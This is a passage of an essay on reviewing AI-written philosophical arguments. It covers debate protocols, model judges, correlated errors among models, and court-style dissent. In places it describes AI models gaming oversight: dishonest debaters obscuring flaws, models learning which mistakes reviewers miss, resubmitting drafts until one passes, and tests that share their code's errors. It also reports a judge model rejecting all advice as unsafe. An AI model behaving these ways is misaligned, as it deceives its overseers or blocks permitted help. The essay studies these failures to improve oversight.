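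Authentic and contrived dissent may also work together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups of three repeatedly decide how to divide money between two alternatives. Groups often keep putting money into a losing choice, but these groups did so less when their members had disagreed at the start and one of them also played devil's advocate. Persisting is not always a mistake, so this task had no simple answer key either.

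Courts use both kinds of dissent. Lawyers argue for the side that hired them, while a dissenting judge has heard both sides and chosen one. If Nemeth is right, the other judges should take the dissent more seriously than the losing lawyer's brief, even when the two contain the same arguments.

### Two models argue and a judge decides

Assigned dissent is much easier to arrange among language models, because a developer can tell one model to argue for an answer and another to argue against it. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed using such arguments to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Their paper, *AI safety via debate*, describes two models arguing for opposing answers before a weaker judge, either a person or another model. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and the developers train the debaters to win.

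The proposal rests on the hope that it is harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one. A judge may be unable to check a long argument, but an opponent can point to a false step, and the judge then needs to check only that step. Irving and his co-authors proved a mathematical version of this, in which a judge with limited computing power can settle much harder problems by hearing two perfectly skilled debaters than by hearing one adviser. They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. A judging program that saw only six pixels of an image identified 59.4 percent of the digits, but its accuracy rose to 88.9 percent when two debaters chose which pixels to reveal.

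In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about long stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Model judges answered 48 percent of the questions correctly without help and 76 percent after reading a debate. Human judges improved from 60 to 88 percent. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks the same year. Judges did clearly better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information.

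All of these tasks had answer keys, and debate, like human dissent, helped most when somebody knew facts that the decision-maker did not. When a dishonest debater misquotes a story, the opponent can easily expose the error by producing the real passage, but quoting a passage can't settle whether a moral principle is plausible.

The theory also has a gap, because a dishonest debater can offer an argument with so many steps that its opponent can tell it must be wrong somewhere but can't find the flaw. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One model, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, assigns each claim a probability. The prover can then challenge an estimate, and the debate moves to that claim, which the prover breaks down in turn. The estimator doesn't have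 to find the flawed step, only to give probabilities that the prover can't show to be wrong.

Brown-Cohen and his co-authors proved that, under this procedure, an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent. The proof requires the argument to be stable, which roughly means that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. It also requires that the judge can settle the simplest claims correctly. An argument that combines many independent pieces of evidence might meet both conditions. Many philosophical arguments would fail them, because the conclusion depends on a single disputed premise.

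### Questions that divide people

Most research on model judges and debaters avoids questions on which people disagree. For *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected about 900 such questions, each with two possible answers. Some were moral dilemmas, such as whether doctors should perform a procedure that would paralyse one patient in order to save four others from paralysis. Others concerned causation, taste, manners, politics or unsolved problems, such as whether there are parallel universes. Where the researchers had data on how people answered, they generally kept only questions on which no answer had more than 70 percent support.

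The study put the questions to five language models in three ways. In the first, the models could agree, disagree or call the matter debatable. In the second, they judged short arguments for each side by comparing or scoring them, and could declare a tie. In the third, two copies of a model debated opposite sides for three rounds and a third copy decided.

The models were fairly neutral when they answered questions directly but much more likely to take a side when they judged arguments or debates. The judges gave weight to the quality of the reasoning and its presentation. Judges of debates tended to keep their initial view whichever models were debating, so the debates may have given them little that could change the result. The debaters were devil's advocates, since the researchers had told them what to argue. Nemeth's participants also kept their first opinion when they faced a devil's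 advocate. But the cause may be different here, because the judge was a copy of the same model as the debaters and could probably have produced their arguments itself.

These questions had no answer key, so taking a side wasn't necessarily a mistake. Some of them, such as whether parallel universes exist, do have an answer, even if people disagree about it. A judge can also reasonably find one side better argued and still regard the question as open. Even so, a developer who knows that a model gives balanced answers cannot assume that it will be a balanced judge. Models have changed a lot since this test, so newer ones may behave differently, but the same check would work on them.

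### Models that make the same mistakes

A second model adds little to a review if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Elliot Kim and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the more accurate models also shared many of their errors with models from other companies.

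Shashwat Goel and colleagues found a similar pattern that year in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. After adjusting for each model's accuracy, they found that different models' mistakes had become more alike as models became more capable. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. A developer who picks the best available models as reviewers may therefore get accurate reviewers that tend to make the same mistakes.

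Both studies needed an answer key to tell shared mistakes from shared insights. If ten models all accept an argument about personal identity, their agreement alone doesn't show whether they recognised a good argument or learned the same view from much the same books and websites.

A mistake in a piece of work can also spread to the test meant to check it. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, asked models to write code for engineering simulations, such as how a plate bends under a load, and compared the results with reference solutions. In one part of the study, the models could run, test and revise their code before submitting it. The researchers examined 249 runs in which a model submitted wrong code after checking its own work. In 28.5 percent of these runs, about 71, the model's tests contained the same error as its code, so the wrong code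 passed.

In 70.3 percent of the runs, the model had relied on generic consistency checks. A simulation can conserve energy and give smooth, symmetrical results while solving the wrong problem. The same weakness affects reviews of philosophical arguments, since a reviewer who looks only for contradictions will pass any mistaken theory that is self-consistent.

Hamdi and colleagues also gave the coding and the testing to separate agents, which produced the highest scores in the study. The estimated chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed was 88.8 percent, compared with at most 78.8 percent when one model did both jobs. They call this test exploratory, and it covered only 17 tasks. They also used language models to sort the failed runs into types, so the 28.5 percent figure depends partly on how well those models recognised a shared error.

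### Giving way to a wrong majority

Developers sometimes let several models discuss a question, hoping the best argument will win. Andrea Wynn, Harsh Satija and Gillian Hadfield tested this in 2025, in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*. Each model answered a question, read the others' answers and reasons, and then answered again. Accuracy sometimes fell as the discussion went on, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. Models often gave up a correct answer after reading a peer's faulty reasoning, and tended to agree when they should have objected.

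The students who chose a pilot did better in this respect. When one of three students preferred the right candidate, the group chose that candidate 62 percent of the time, even though that student had no more information than the others. The two experiments used different tasks, so they don't show that people are generally better than models at holding out against a majority. But the students had to explain themselves to people who didn't share their information, whereas models that have learned to be agreeable may treat a peer's answer as a correction.

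When a model gives way, its answer gets worse and the record doesn't show that it disagreed. As on Taft's Court, a reader sees only the agreement and has no reason to look further. Saving each model's first answer would keep the disagreement visible. Food inspectors in King County did something similar when they scored each kitchen separately before comparing results.

This task had an answer key, so the researchers could tell when a model had moved from a right answer to a wrong one. On a question without a key, they would see only that the model had changed its answer, not whether it had given in or had learned something, as Justices Black, Douglas and Murphy said they had about the flag salute.

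### Judges that contradict themselves

Researchers can detect some of a model judge's errors without an answer key by asking it the same question twice. For *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Feng, Wang and colleagues collected 650 questions and six answers to each. They asked model judges to compare every pair of answers, then asked again with the two answers in the opposite order. A consistent judge should prefer the same answer both times. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most consistent judges in the study, but even they were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult comparisons, where all six answers came from the same model.

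The reasoning that gave a minimum error rate for asylum judges applies here too. If each pair has one right verdict and a quarter of the pairs get conflicting verdicts, at least one verdict in eight must be wrong. The true error rate could be much higher, since a judge that always preferred the longer answer would be perfectly consistent and often wrong.

Feng and colleagues also checked whether model judges' preferences formed a coherent ranking, which is impossible if a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They think models often apply a different standard to each pair. Judges became more consistent when they first wrote down their criteria, which reduced conflicting verdicts on single pairs by 16.1 percent. Panels of models improved consistency by up to 15 percent, while more reasoning before a verdict helped only a little. People were inconsistent too, giving conflicting verdicts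 on about a third of the pairs in complex tasks.

Among the 13 models in the study, the more consistent judges tended to score better on two existing tests with answer keys, so consistency seems to be a useful sign of accuracy where researchers can check the answers. Whether the same holds for philosophical arguments is unknown, but a judge that changes its verdict when the order changes is unreliable on any subject.

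In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge whether answers to users' questions were safe, again without an answer key. Some questions involved violence or crime, and others asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance. The researchers translated the questions and answers into five other languages to see whether the verdicts would change. The judges were more reliable about violence than about advice, and they often disagreed with one another. Claude Haiku 4.5 found most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all. This looks more like a different standard than a mistake, and averaging the six verdicts would hide it.

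Their results also show that a high rate of agreement can mislead. Command-A, one of the judges, gave the same safety verdict on advice in different languages 98.67 percent of the time. But it gave nearly every answer the same verdict, so almost all of this agreement would be expected by chance. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, it scored 0.09. GPT-4o Mini, which had also written the answers, gave every piece of advice the same safety verdict and therefore agreed with itself completely. The Board of Veterans' Appeals had a similar problem, since reviewers who clear almost everything will rarely contradict each other.

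In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested language models as both candidates and examiners in the examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The three models that took the exam did well enough on the multiple-choice test, but none passed the written part, in which candidates analyse a case and draft a judgment. When models marked the written answers, their marks often differed from those of the official committee. The committee relied on expert judgment rather than an answer key, so another committee might have marked differently. The models also date from early to mid 2025, and current ones may write and mark better.

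### Unanimous juries

If a single model judge is unreliable, a developer can require several to agree. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) studied juries of models that accept a piece of work only if every member calls it correct. The work consisted of database queries, short programs that answer questions such as how many customers ordered a product. The researchers wrote 82 questions about an online shop, and six models each wrote a query for every question, for a total of 492. The researchers ran each query on ten versions of the database and counted it as correct only if it gave the right result on all ten, so the task had an exact answer key.

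The same six models then served as jurors, in every combination of one to six. Single judges varied a lot in quality. Small unanimous juries of strong models accepted fewer wrong queries and still passed many of the good ones, but the results depended heavily on which models were on the jury.

Unanimity appeals to developers because it can screen out most wrong queries. If each of three jurors would accept 20 percent of wrong queries and 90 percent of right ones, and they err independently, the jury accepts fewer than 1 percent of wrong queries and 73 percent of right ones. A person can check the queries that the jury rejects. But if all three jurors accept the same wrong queries, the jury accepts as many as a single juror would. Ullah and Serwadda's rates of false acceptance also rest on few wrong queries, because most of the six models answered nearly every question correctly.

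Requiring a jury of models to agree on a database query is meant to reject doubtful code. The same rule, applied to contested philosophical arguments, would tend to reject any argument that one of the models found unconvincing, as it would have rejected Harlan's dissent in *Plessy* in 1896. The arguments that survived would be those that fit the models' shared opinions.

### When three judges agree and are wrong

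A developer could have three models judge every case and call in a fourth only to settle disagreements, instead of rejecting work whenever judges disagree. This costs less than running the fourth model on every case, but a case on which the first three agree gets no further review.

Suppose three models give yes-or-no verdicts on 1,000 arguments and each is right 80 percent of the time. The table compares models that err independently with models that all make the same mistake on 100 arguments and err independently on the rest.

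| | Independent mistakes | 100 shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that go to the fourth model | 480 | 267 |
| Unanimous verdicts that are wrong | 8 | 101 |
| Errors left if the fourth model is right 80% of the time | 104 | 155 |
| Errors left if the fourth model is always right | 8 | 101 |

When the judges share mistakes, even a perfect fourth model leaves 101 errors, because those cases never reach it. The judges also agree more often, so fewer cases need a fourth opinion. A developer who treated disagreement as the sign of a problem would conclude that these judges were the more reliable ones.

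Courts that wait for an appeal can miss errors in a similar way, but the losing party has a reason to appeal even when all the judges agree. When models review arguments, nobody has that role unless the developer creates it. One remedy is to send a random sample of unanimous verdicts to a reviewer likely to make different mistakes, such as a person or a model trained very differently.

If the task has an answer key, the developer can use the sample to estimate what share of unanimous verdicts are wrong. With the shared mistakes in the table, an average of 14 percent of the sampled verdicts would be wrong, which would show that agreement among these judges was weak evidence. Without an answer key, the reviewer can still catch a misquoted source or an invalid step that all three judges missed, but if she disagrees with them about a contested premise, the sample does not show who is right.

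## Review and recorded dissent for philosophical work by AI

Carlsmith thinks conceptual alignment research is harder to evaluate than experimental work, and so harder to hand over to AI systems, because it has no answer key. He sorts research by how people tell good work from bad. In some fields they can measure quality with a number, such as how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Biologists and physicists have to ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was useful, but they keep correcting their answers with new data and mathematics, and they mostly end up agreeing. Conceptual research, in which Carlsmith includes forecasts of the distant future, has no such checks. He believes people do make progress in it, but their disagreements are widespread and hard to resolve.

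People who review human work can also rely on assumptions about the author that may not hold for an AI. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes a suspect's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because she doubts that he could have invented it. If he were far cleverer, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, someone who reads a colleague's argument usually knows that the colleague was trying to get it right. An AI model may have learned to write what its evaluators like to read, even if it has no hidden plan. Mistakes may also be more serious in alignment research. When a flawed idea ruins a training run, the developer can try again, but a flaw in the argument that a powerful system is safe might not be found until the system has done serious harm.

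Carlsmith suggests automating the experimental work first and using it to find out which methods of review work. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether people who miss them unaided can find them with a model's help. They could also keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. Other tests could ask a model to forecast events that happened after its training data ends, or to predict what a small simulated civilisation will do next. He also thinks philosophers agree more about which objections are forceful than about the big questions, so researchers could test methods of review on those narrower points.

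Nearly all of these tests rely on an existing answer key. A researcher can plant an invalid step or a false report of what Kant wrote, but she can't plant the less defensible side of a hard question unless she already knows which side that is. The tests could therefore show whether a method catches plain mistakes in philosophical writing, which would be valuable, but not whether it improves anyone's judgment about contested premises. Carlsmith allows in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that ethics may be especially difficult to evaluate, and that its answers may be specific to humans rather than objectively correct. If so, much of ethics would resemble Hart's uncertain edge of the law.

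### Three tests in one score

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked with the AI company Anthropic to measure how well models handle questions of this kind. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests into one score, on which random guessing earns 0.

| Test | What the model does | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
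|---|---|---|---|
| Rating arguments | Rates 1,461 objections to 560 short texts | 60% | About 85 |
| Consistency | Gives probabilities and preferences that ought to fit together | 20% | 100 |
| Decision theory | Answers 407 multiple-choice questions | 20% | 100, or very close |

The weighted ceiling is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100, or 91. On 10 August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Two of the six authors work at Anthropic, which is a reason for someone outside to check the ranking.

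The overall score makes the remaining gap look smaller than it is on the harder tests. The model Claude Fable 5 already answered 98 percent of the decision-theory questions correctly. Guessing would get 40 percent, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, so 98 percent is about 97 on a scale where guessing scores zero. A model with that result and an overall score of 73.6 would average about 68 on the other two tests, where the ceiling averages 89.

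Only the decision-theory test has an ordinary answer key. Its questions ask what follows when, for example, somebody can predict the model's choice or the model deals with a near copy of itself. Another 130 questions ask which theory of choice the model favours, but these don't count toward the score because they have no objectively correct answers.

For its main test, *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) relies on the idea that people can judge an argument more easily than the conclusion it supports. In one of its examples, a text claims to derive a moral "ought" from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The objection that the first premise already contains an "ought" is weaker than it sounds, because that premise only reports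 what Aunt Dahlia believes. A better objection is that the second premise contains the "ought", because saying that all her beliefs are true implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do.

Three people rated both objections on a scale from 0 to 1. They gave the bad one 0, 0 and 0.05, and the good one 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave the bad one 0.9. The raters did not need a theory of morality to see that the model had accepted a persuasive but mistaken argument.

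Each objection gets an overall rating and six others, including how central the attacked claim is, how well the attack succeeds and how much of the objection is true. Epoch AI reports the test score as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The experts disagree enough that even an ideal judge would reach a correlation of only about 0.85, and so account for roughly 72 percent of the variation in their ratings.

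The consistency test needs no expert ratings. If a model gives one claim a 40 percent chance of being true, and gives that claim and another a 60 percent chance of both being true, at least one number is wrong, because two claims can't be more likely to both be true than either is alone. To make the numbers consistent, the model would have to change them by at least 20 points in total. Models wrote almost 14,000 checks like this one, and the score counts only the 567 that the researchers approved by hand. As with the asylum judges, a contradiction proves there is a mistake somewhere, but a model with a consistent and wrong theory would get full marks.

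### One rater and her colleagues

Most of the expert ratings come from Emery Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the 1,461 objections. There are 2,140 ratings altogether, and about 50 objections have at least four each, so at least roughly three in five have only one. For those, the "average" expert rating is nearly always Cooper's own. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses a version of the dataset with 763 objections and scores models by how close they come to a single reference rater.

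One text claims that poverty doesn't make people less free, only less able to use their freedom, because only interference by others restricts freedom. The objection is that if one person was born without legs and another had their legs removed at birth by their government, it would be odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Three raters gave the objection overall scores of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, while Cooper gave it 0.35.

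Cooper and colleagues measure the distance between two sets of ratings with a formula that gives half the weight to the overall rating. Suppose a model gave this objection the same ratings as Alexander Kastner, one of the three raters. Its distance would be 0.002 from Chi Nguyen, another rater, but 0.31 from Cooper. GPT-5's average distance from Cooper was 0.21, so a model that agreed with the majority here would appear to have made an unusually bad mistake.

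Cooper's ratings are usually closer to her colleagues'. Each of the three colleagues differed from her first ratings by an average of between 0.14 and 0.16 on the objections they had both rated, compared with about 0.20 to 0.21 for GPT-5 on the same objections. That suggests the raters share a standard that models had not yet fully learned. But the raters are a small group with similar interests, and the researchers accept that others might have produced different results. A panel of theologians, for example, might agree with one another just as closely but disagree with this panel.

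A model could also do well by guessing who wrote an objection, without following the argument. In the dataset, objections written by models are disproportionately weak, while the long ones the researchers wrote are almost always strong. The raters couldn't see who had written an objection, but they could often guess, and a model could use the same clues.

The researchers tested their ratings with a procedure somewhat like an appeals court. They chose 52 objections at random, and four to six people rated each one without seeing one another's ratings. The raters then discussed their disagreements for seven to eight hours over two meetings. They were instructed not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. When someone changed a rating, the original stayed on file.

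Most of the large gaps shrank to 0.3 or less. In one case, raters largely agreed on the strength of an objection even though they held opposite views about its conclusion, as the project's founding idea predicts. Three large disagreements remained, over what one text meant, whether another text had already allowed for the objection, and how compelling the comparison between the two people without legs was.

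Before the discussion, Cooper had also rechecked most of her own ratings, and their average distance from the group's final ratings fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could see the best models' verdicts as she did this, but felt that they added little to the benefit of looking twice. Some of the closeness is automatic, because the final ratings include hers. Still, a second look by the same person seems easy enough to try before anyone convenes a panel.

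The meetings took between half an hour and an hour of people's time per objection. Discussing all 1,461 objections at that rate would take roughly 800 to 1,350 hours, so people who want to hold full hearings have to choose which judgments get one.

### Borrowing from courts

Some legal scholars already look to law for help with alignment. Nicholas Caputo argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that law and alignment share a structure, since both use written language to try to shape how a powerful decision-maker will act in unforeseen cases. Noam Kolt and colleagues, in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), propose that AI systems could comply with legal rules and borrow lawyers' methods of interpretation, and that legal concepts could serve as a blueprint for making these systems reliable and trustworthy. Appeals and dissents could be part of such a blueprint, with the narrower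 job of checking a piece of reasoning after an AI system has produced it.

The rating test for the 52 objections already has blind first judgments, a hearing and a record of who changed their mind. But it was meant to check a dataset, and nobody had to decide whether to rely on any of the arguments. A system for making such decisions would have to settle several questions that courts settle by law or habit.

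### Who objects when nobody has lost

Courts hear from losing parties, who often know what went wrong. An AI system's argument about personal identity has no losing party. The closest substitute is someone who has to rely on the argument, such as an engineer whose safety plan assumes its conclusion. She has a reason to look for flaws, but she may also hope not to find any, because a flaw would delay her plan.

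A developer could instead reward models for good objections. Suppose an objection takes 3 units of computing budget to prepare and earns 10 if the reviewers uphold it, and the reviewers are right 90 percent of the time. An objection to a real flaw would earn 9 on average and a baseless one would earn 1, so only objections to real flaws would be worth preparing. This would meet Shavell's condition for a useful appeal, at least for invalid steps and misquoted sources. On a contested premise, the reward would go to whichever model best guessed what the reviewers already believed. It might be better to reward upheld objections only for plain mistakes, and to let models object to premises without gaining or losing any budget.

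Someone also has to judge the new objections. Cooper and her co-authors have one model write an objection and a second model rate it. Before rating it, the second model is shown the rating instructions and other rated objections to the same text. They report in their introduction to the index that the ratings are fairly accurate.

Models that object for a reward are devil's advocates, and Nemeth's volunteers gained little from devil's advocates. A developer could get closer to authentic dissent by asking several models the question before showing them the argument, then inviting objections from those whose answers differed from the argument's conclusion. It is unclear whether a model holds a view as a judge does, but its objection would at least match the answer it gave without being told which side to take.

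A lack of objections to an argument proves little, because other people can check a reviewer's report that nothing is missing only by repeating her search. If she points out a gap, they can check directly whether it is real.

### What the reviewers see

Reviewers of philosophical work have less need than appeals judges to stay within a fixed record, because they have no witnesses to recall. They can raise an objection that the author never considered and send the argument back for an answer, as a court remands a case.

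Reviewers also need to know how the argument was produced. Suppose a reviewer wrongly accepts one bad argument in ten, and each mistake is independent of the others. If a model writes 20 bad arguments for the same conclusion and submits them until one passes, it has an 88 percent chance of getting one accepted. The one that passes may look like an honest first attempt. A reviewer who knew about the 19 other drafts would trust it much less, for the same reason that Carlsmith's detective would distrust an alibi from a brilliant liar. The record should therefore include discarded drafts, other conclusions the model reached and the instructions it received.

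Training can have the same effect on a far larger scale. If a developer rewards a model whenever reviewers approve of its arguments, the model may learn which mistakes those reviewers tend to miss, and there may be no discarded drafts to reveal this. Keeping some reviewers' verdicts out of training would give the developer a partial check, because the model could not have adapted to those reviewers directly.

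Many of the raters' disagreements arose because a text left unclear what its author already knew. One text proposed that governments should mix ethnic groups across housing districts, if necessary by relocating households and compensating them. Four raters scored the objection that people have a right to choose where they live at 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70, partly because they differed over whether the author had already weighed that cost. If the record contains the familiar objections and the author's replies, reviewers won't have to guess which objections the author has considered.

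### When to defer

Reviewers can read everything an AI author read, so the author has no advantage over them like that of a trial judge who saw the witnesses. They therefore have no reason to defer to the author on whether a quotation is accurate or a step in an argument is valid.

The case for restraint is stronger when a premise is contested, because rejecting it may reflect only the reviewer's outlook. A reviewer could ask whether an informed person could accept the premise, and whether the author has said plainly that the conclusion depends on it. If both answers are yes, she can uphold the argument as showing what follows from the premise, without endorsing the premise. Anyone who relied on the argument would then know what they were assuming.

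When Cooper and colleagues discussed small differences between ratings near the ends of the scale, such as 0.01 against 0.1, they usually found a concrete reason. Between about 0.2 and 0.8, they sometimes found no reason for a gap of almost 0.3. A rule modelled on clear error could therefore let a contested step stand unless several reviewers, working separately, rated an objection to it near the top of the scale. That would prevent many reversals that reflect only differences in taste. It could also become an excuse for approving nearly everything, as happened at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, so plain mistakes would need a stricter rule.

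### Reviewers who miss the same things

A panel of models from different companies can still share mistakes. Comparing the flaws each reviewer finds gives a rough idea of how many they have missed. If one reviewer finds 12 flaws in a long argument, another finds 10, and 8 are on both lists, a standard estimate puts the total at 12 × 10 ÷ 8, or 15. Together they have found 14, so about one remains.

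That estimate assumes the two reviewers search independently. Suppose the argument contains ten more flaws that neither reviewer can see because both learned from much the same books. Their lists would be the same as before, and the estimate would still be 15. Planted mistakes can expose some of these blind spots, but a person who shares a blind spot won't think to plant a mistake there.

A developer could use the decision-theory questions without agreed answers to choose a panel of reviewers with different leanings. Each model's answers show which theory it tends to favour when nobody has given it a side. A mixed panel would be more likely to include a reviewer who objects to a premise that the others take for granted. This works only for known disputes, because a developer can't select for disagreement about an assumption that nobody has noticed.

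Cooper and her colleagues also used disagreement to build the dataset. They had models write many objections and kept some on which the best model judges disagreed. They also kept some that those judges rated highly, and people found that a number of these didn't deserve their high ratings. If the researchers had looked only at the disputed objections, they would have missed mistakes that the judges shared. People should therefore review some of the arguments that a panel approves, and at least a few of those people should come from outside the group that chose the panel.

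### Dissents too many to read

Judges dissent sparingly, but models can write dissents at almost no cost. If five models each wrote two dissents on each of 1,000 arguments, they would produce 10,000, more than the 5,795 Supreme Court dissents in Hinkle and Nelson's study. Many would repeat one another, and reading them all at ten minutes each would take about 1,700 hours.

Storing 10,000 dissents is easy, but readers need to be able to find the few that matter to them. Each dissent could begin with the same entries: the premise it rejects, the reason, how much of the argument depends on that premise, and what evidence would support the dissent. Reviewers could adapt the researchers' rating instructions, which already cover how central an objection is and whether it sticks to one issue. If a developer files dissents by premise, anyone who later builds an argument on the same premise can find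 the old objections to it. Near-identical dissents from copies of one model can go into a single entry, since the copies aren't independent critics.

Ranking the dissents is riskier. If readers see only the dissents that other models rate highly, they will miss any that go against the models' shared opinions. The majority in *Plessy* would presumably have rated Harlan's dissent low. Readers could instead see the few highest-rated dissents and one or two drawn at random from the rest. Most of the random ones would probably be poor, but readers would have some chance of finding a good one that the models had rated low.

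### What reopens a question

A court usually returns to a question when a new case raises it, and often the main change since the earlier ruling is in who sits on the court. The same problem is more acute with AI because developers release new models every few months. If a new model rejects an argument that its predecessor accepted, that may be a reason to re-examine the argument, but, like a change of judges, it doesn't by itself show that the earlier verdict was wrong.

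Reviewers could state in each decision what would reopen it. Suitable conditions include a new experimental result, the discovery that a source doesn't support the claim it is cited for, and the failure of an argument on which the reviewed work depends. Writing the conditions down beforehand also makes it harder for people to wait until they know the outcome and then pick the signs of correction that suit them.

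Three justices who had voted for the old flag salute rule later turned against it, which is an unusually good sign that the reversal corrected an error. A model that has been replaced can reconsider its view in this way only if the developer keeps it. The developer can then show it the new objection, but models often give way to faulty reasoning too. To test for this, the developer could show the model the real objection in some runs and a worthless one of the same length and tone in others. If the model gives up its view in 60 percent of runs after the real objection and 55 percent after the worthless one, its change of mind means very little. If the figures are 60 and 10 percent, the content of the objection probably caused the change.

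Even that wouldn't prove the objection right, since a bad objection to the argument about Aunt Dahlia impressed Claude Opus 4. The evidence would be stronger if the people who had approved the argument also changed their minds and explained why, because people are reluctant to admit mistakes. Black, Douglas and Murphy did so with their earlier votes on record. A developer who wants similar evidence needs named reviewers whose decisions are public and who stay long enough to reconsider them.

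### An illustration: two copies and a choice

This case and its numbers are invented. Two copies of an AI system must each decide, without communicating, whether to share a resource or keep it. The table shows what one copy receives.

| Its own choice | If the other copy shares | If the other copy keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 3 | 0 |
| Keep | 4 | 1 |

An AI model writes an argument that each copy should share. Let p be the chance that the other copy makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. The expected payoff is 3p for sharing and p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 3p, for keeping, so sharing is better whenever p is above two thirds. In tests, the copies made the same choice 95 percent of the time, which makes the expected payoff 2.85 for sharing and 1.15 for keeping.

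The developer had already asked several other models, and one of them had recommended keeping. That model now objects that the draft gave the threshold as one half instead of two thirds. The reviewers redo the calculation without deferring to the author and find that the objection is correct. They amend the text but uphold the conclusion, because 95 percent is above either threshold. This is a harmless error, and anyone can confirm that by doing the calculation. Justice Black's colleagues could not check in this way what the judge in *Brown v. Allen* would have decided.

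The model also objects to the argument's premise that a copy should treat its own choice as evidence of what the other copy will do, an approach called evidential decision theory. That theory has serious defenders, but so does its main rival, causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice causes. Neither copy's choice causes the other's, and keeping yields one unit more than sharing whatever the other copy does, so on the causal theory each copy should keep, however high p is.

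The five reviewers uphold the argument three to two, on condition that the text states openly that it assumes the evidential theory. The two dissenters reject that theory. They add that the 95 percent figure comes from copies with identical instructions, although a company would often give its copies different jobs. At the dissenters' suggestion, the reviewers record in the decision that they will reopen the question if copies with different instructions match less than two thirds of the time.

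A year later, researchers test 400 pairs of copies with different instructions, and 240 pairs (60 percent) match. The margin of error is about five points, so the true rate is very probably below two thirds. If the rate is 60 percent whichever choice a copy makes, sharing is worth 1.8 and keeping is worth 2.2. The reviewers reopen the case and limit the conclusion to copies with the same instructions. All five can accept this correction, because the theory behind the argument now favors keeping for the other copies.

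The result supports only the dissent's claims about the tests. The reviewers still disagree about whether a choice should count as evidence, and no matching rate could settle that. The decision can leave the dissent on file under that premise and add another condition, that the reviewers will return to it if someone who voted with the majority is convinced by a new argument against the evidential theory. That may take a long time, and the causal theory could be correct even if nobody on the panel ever changes their mind.
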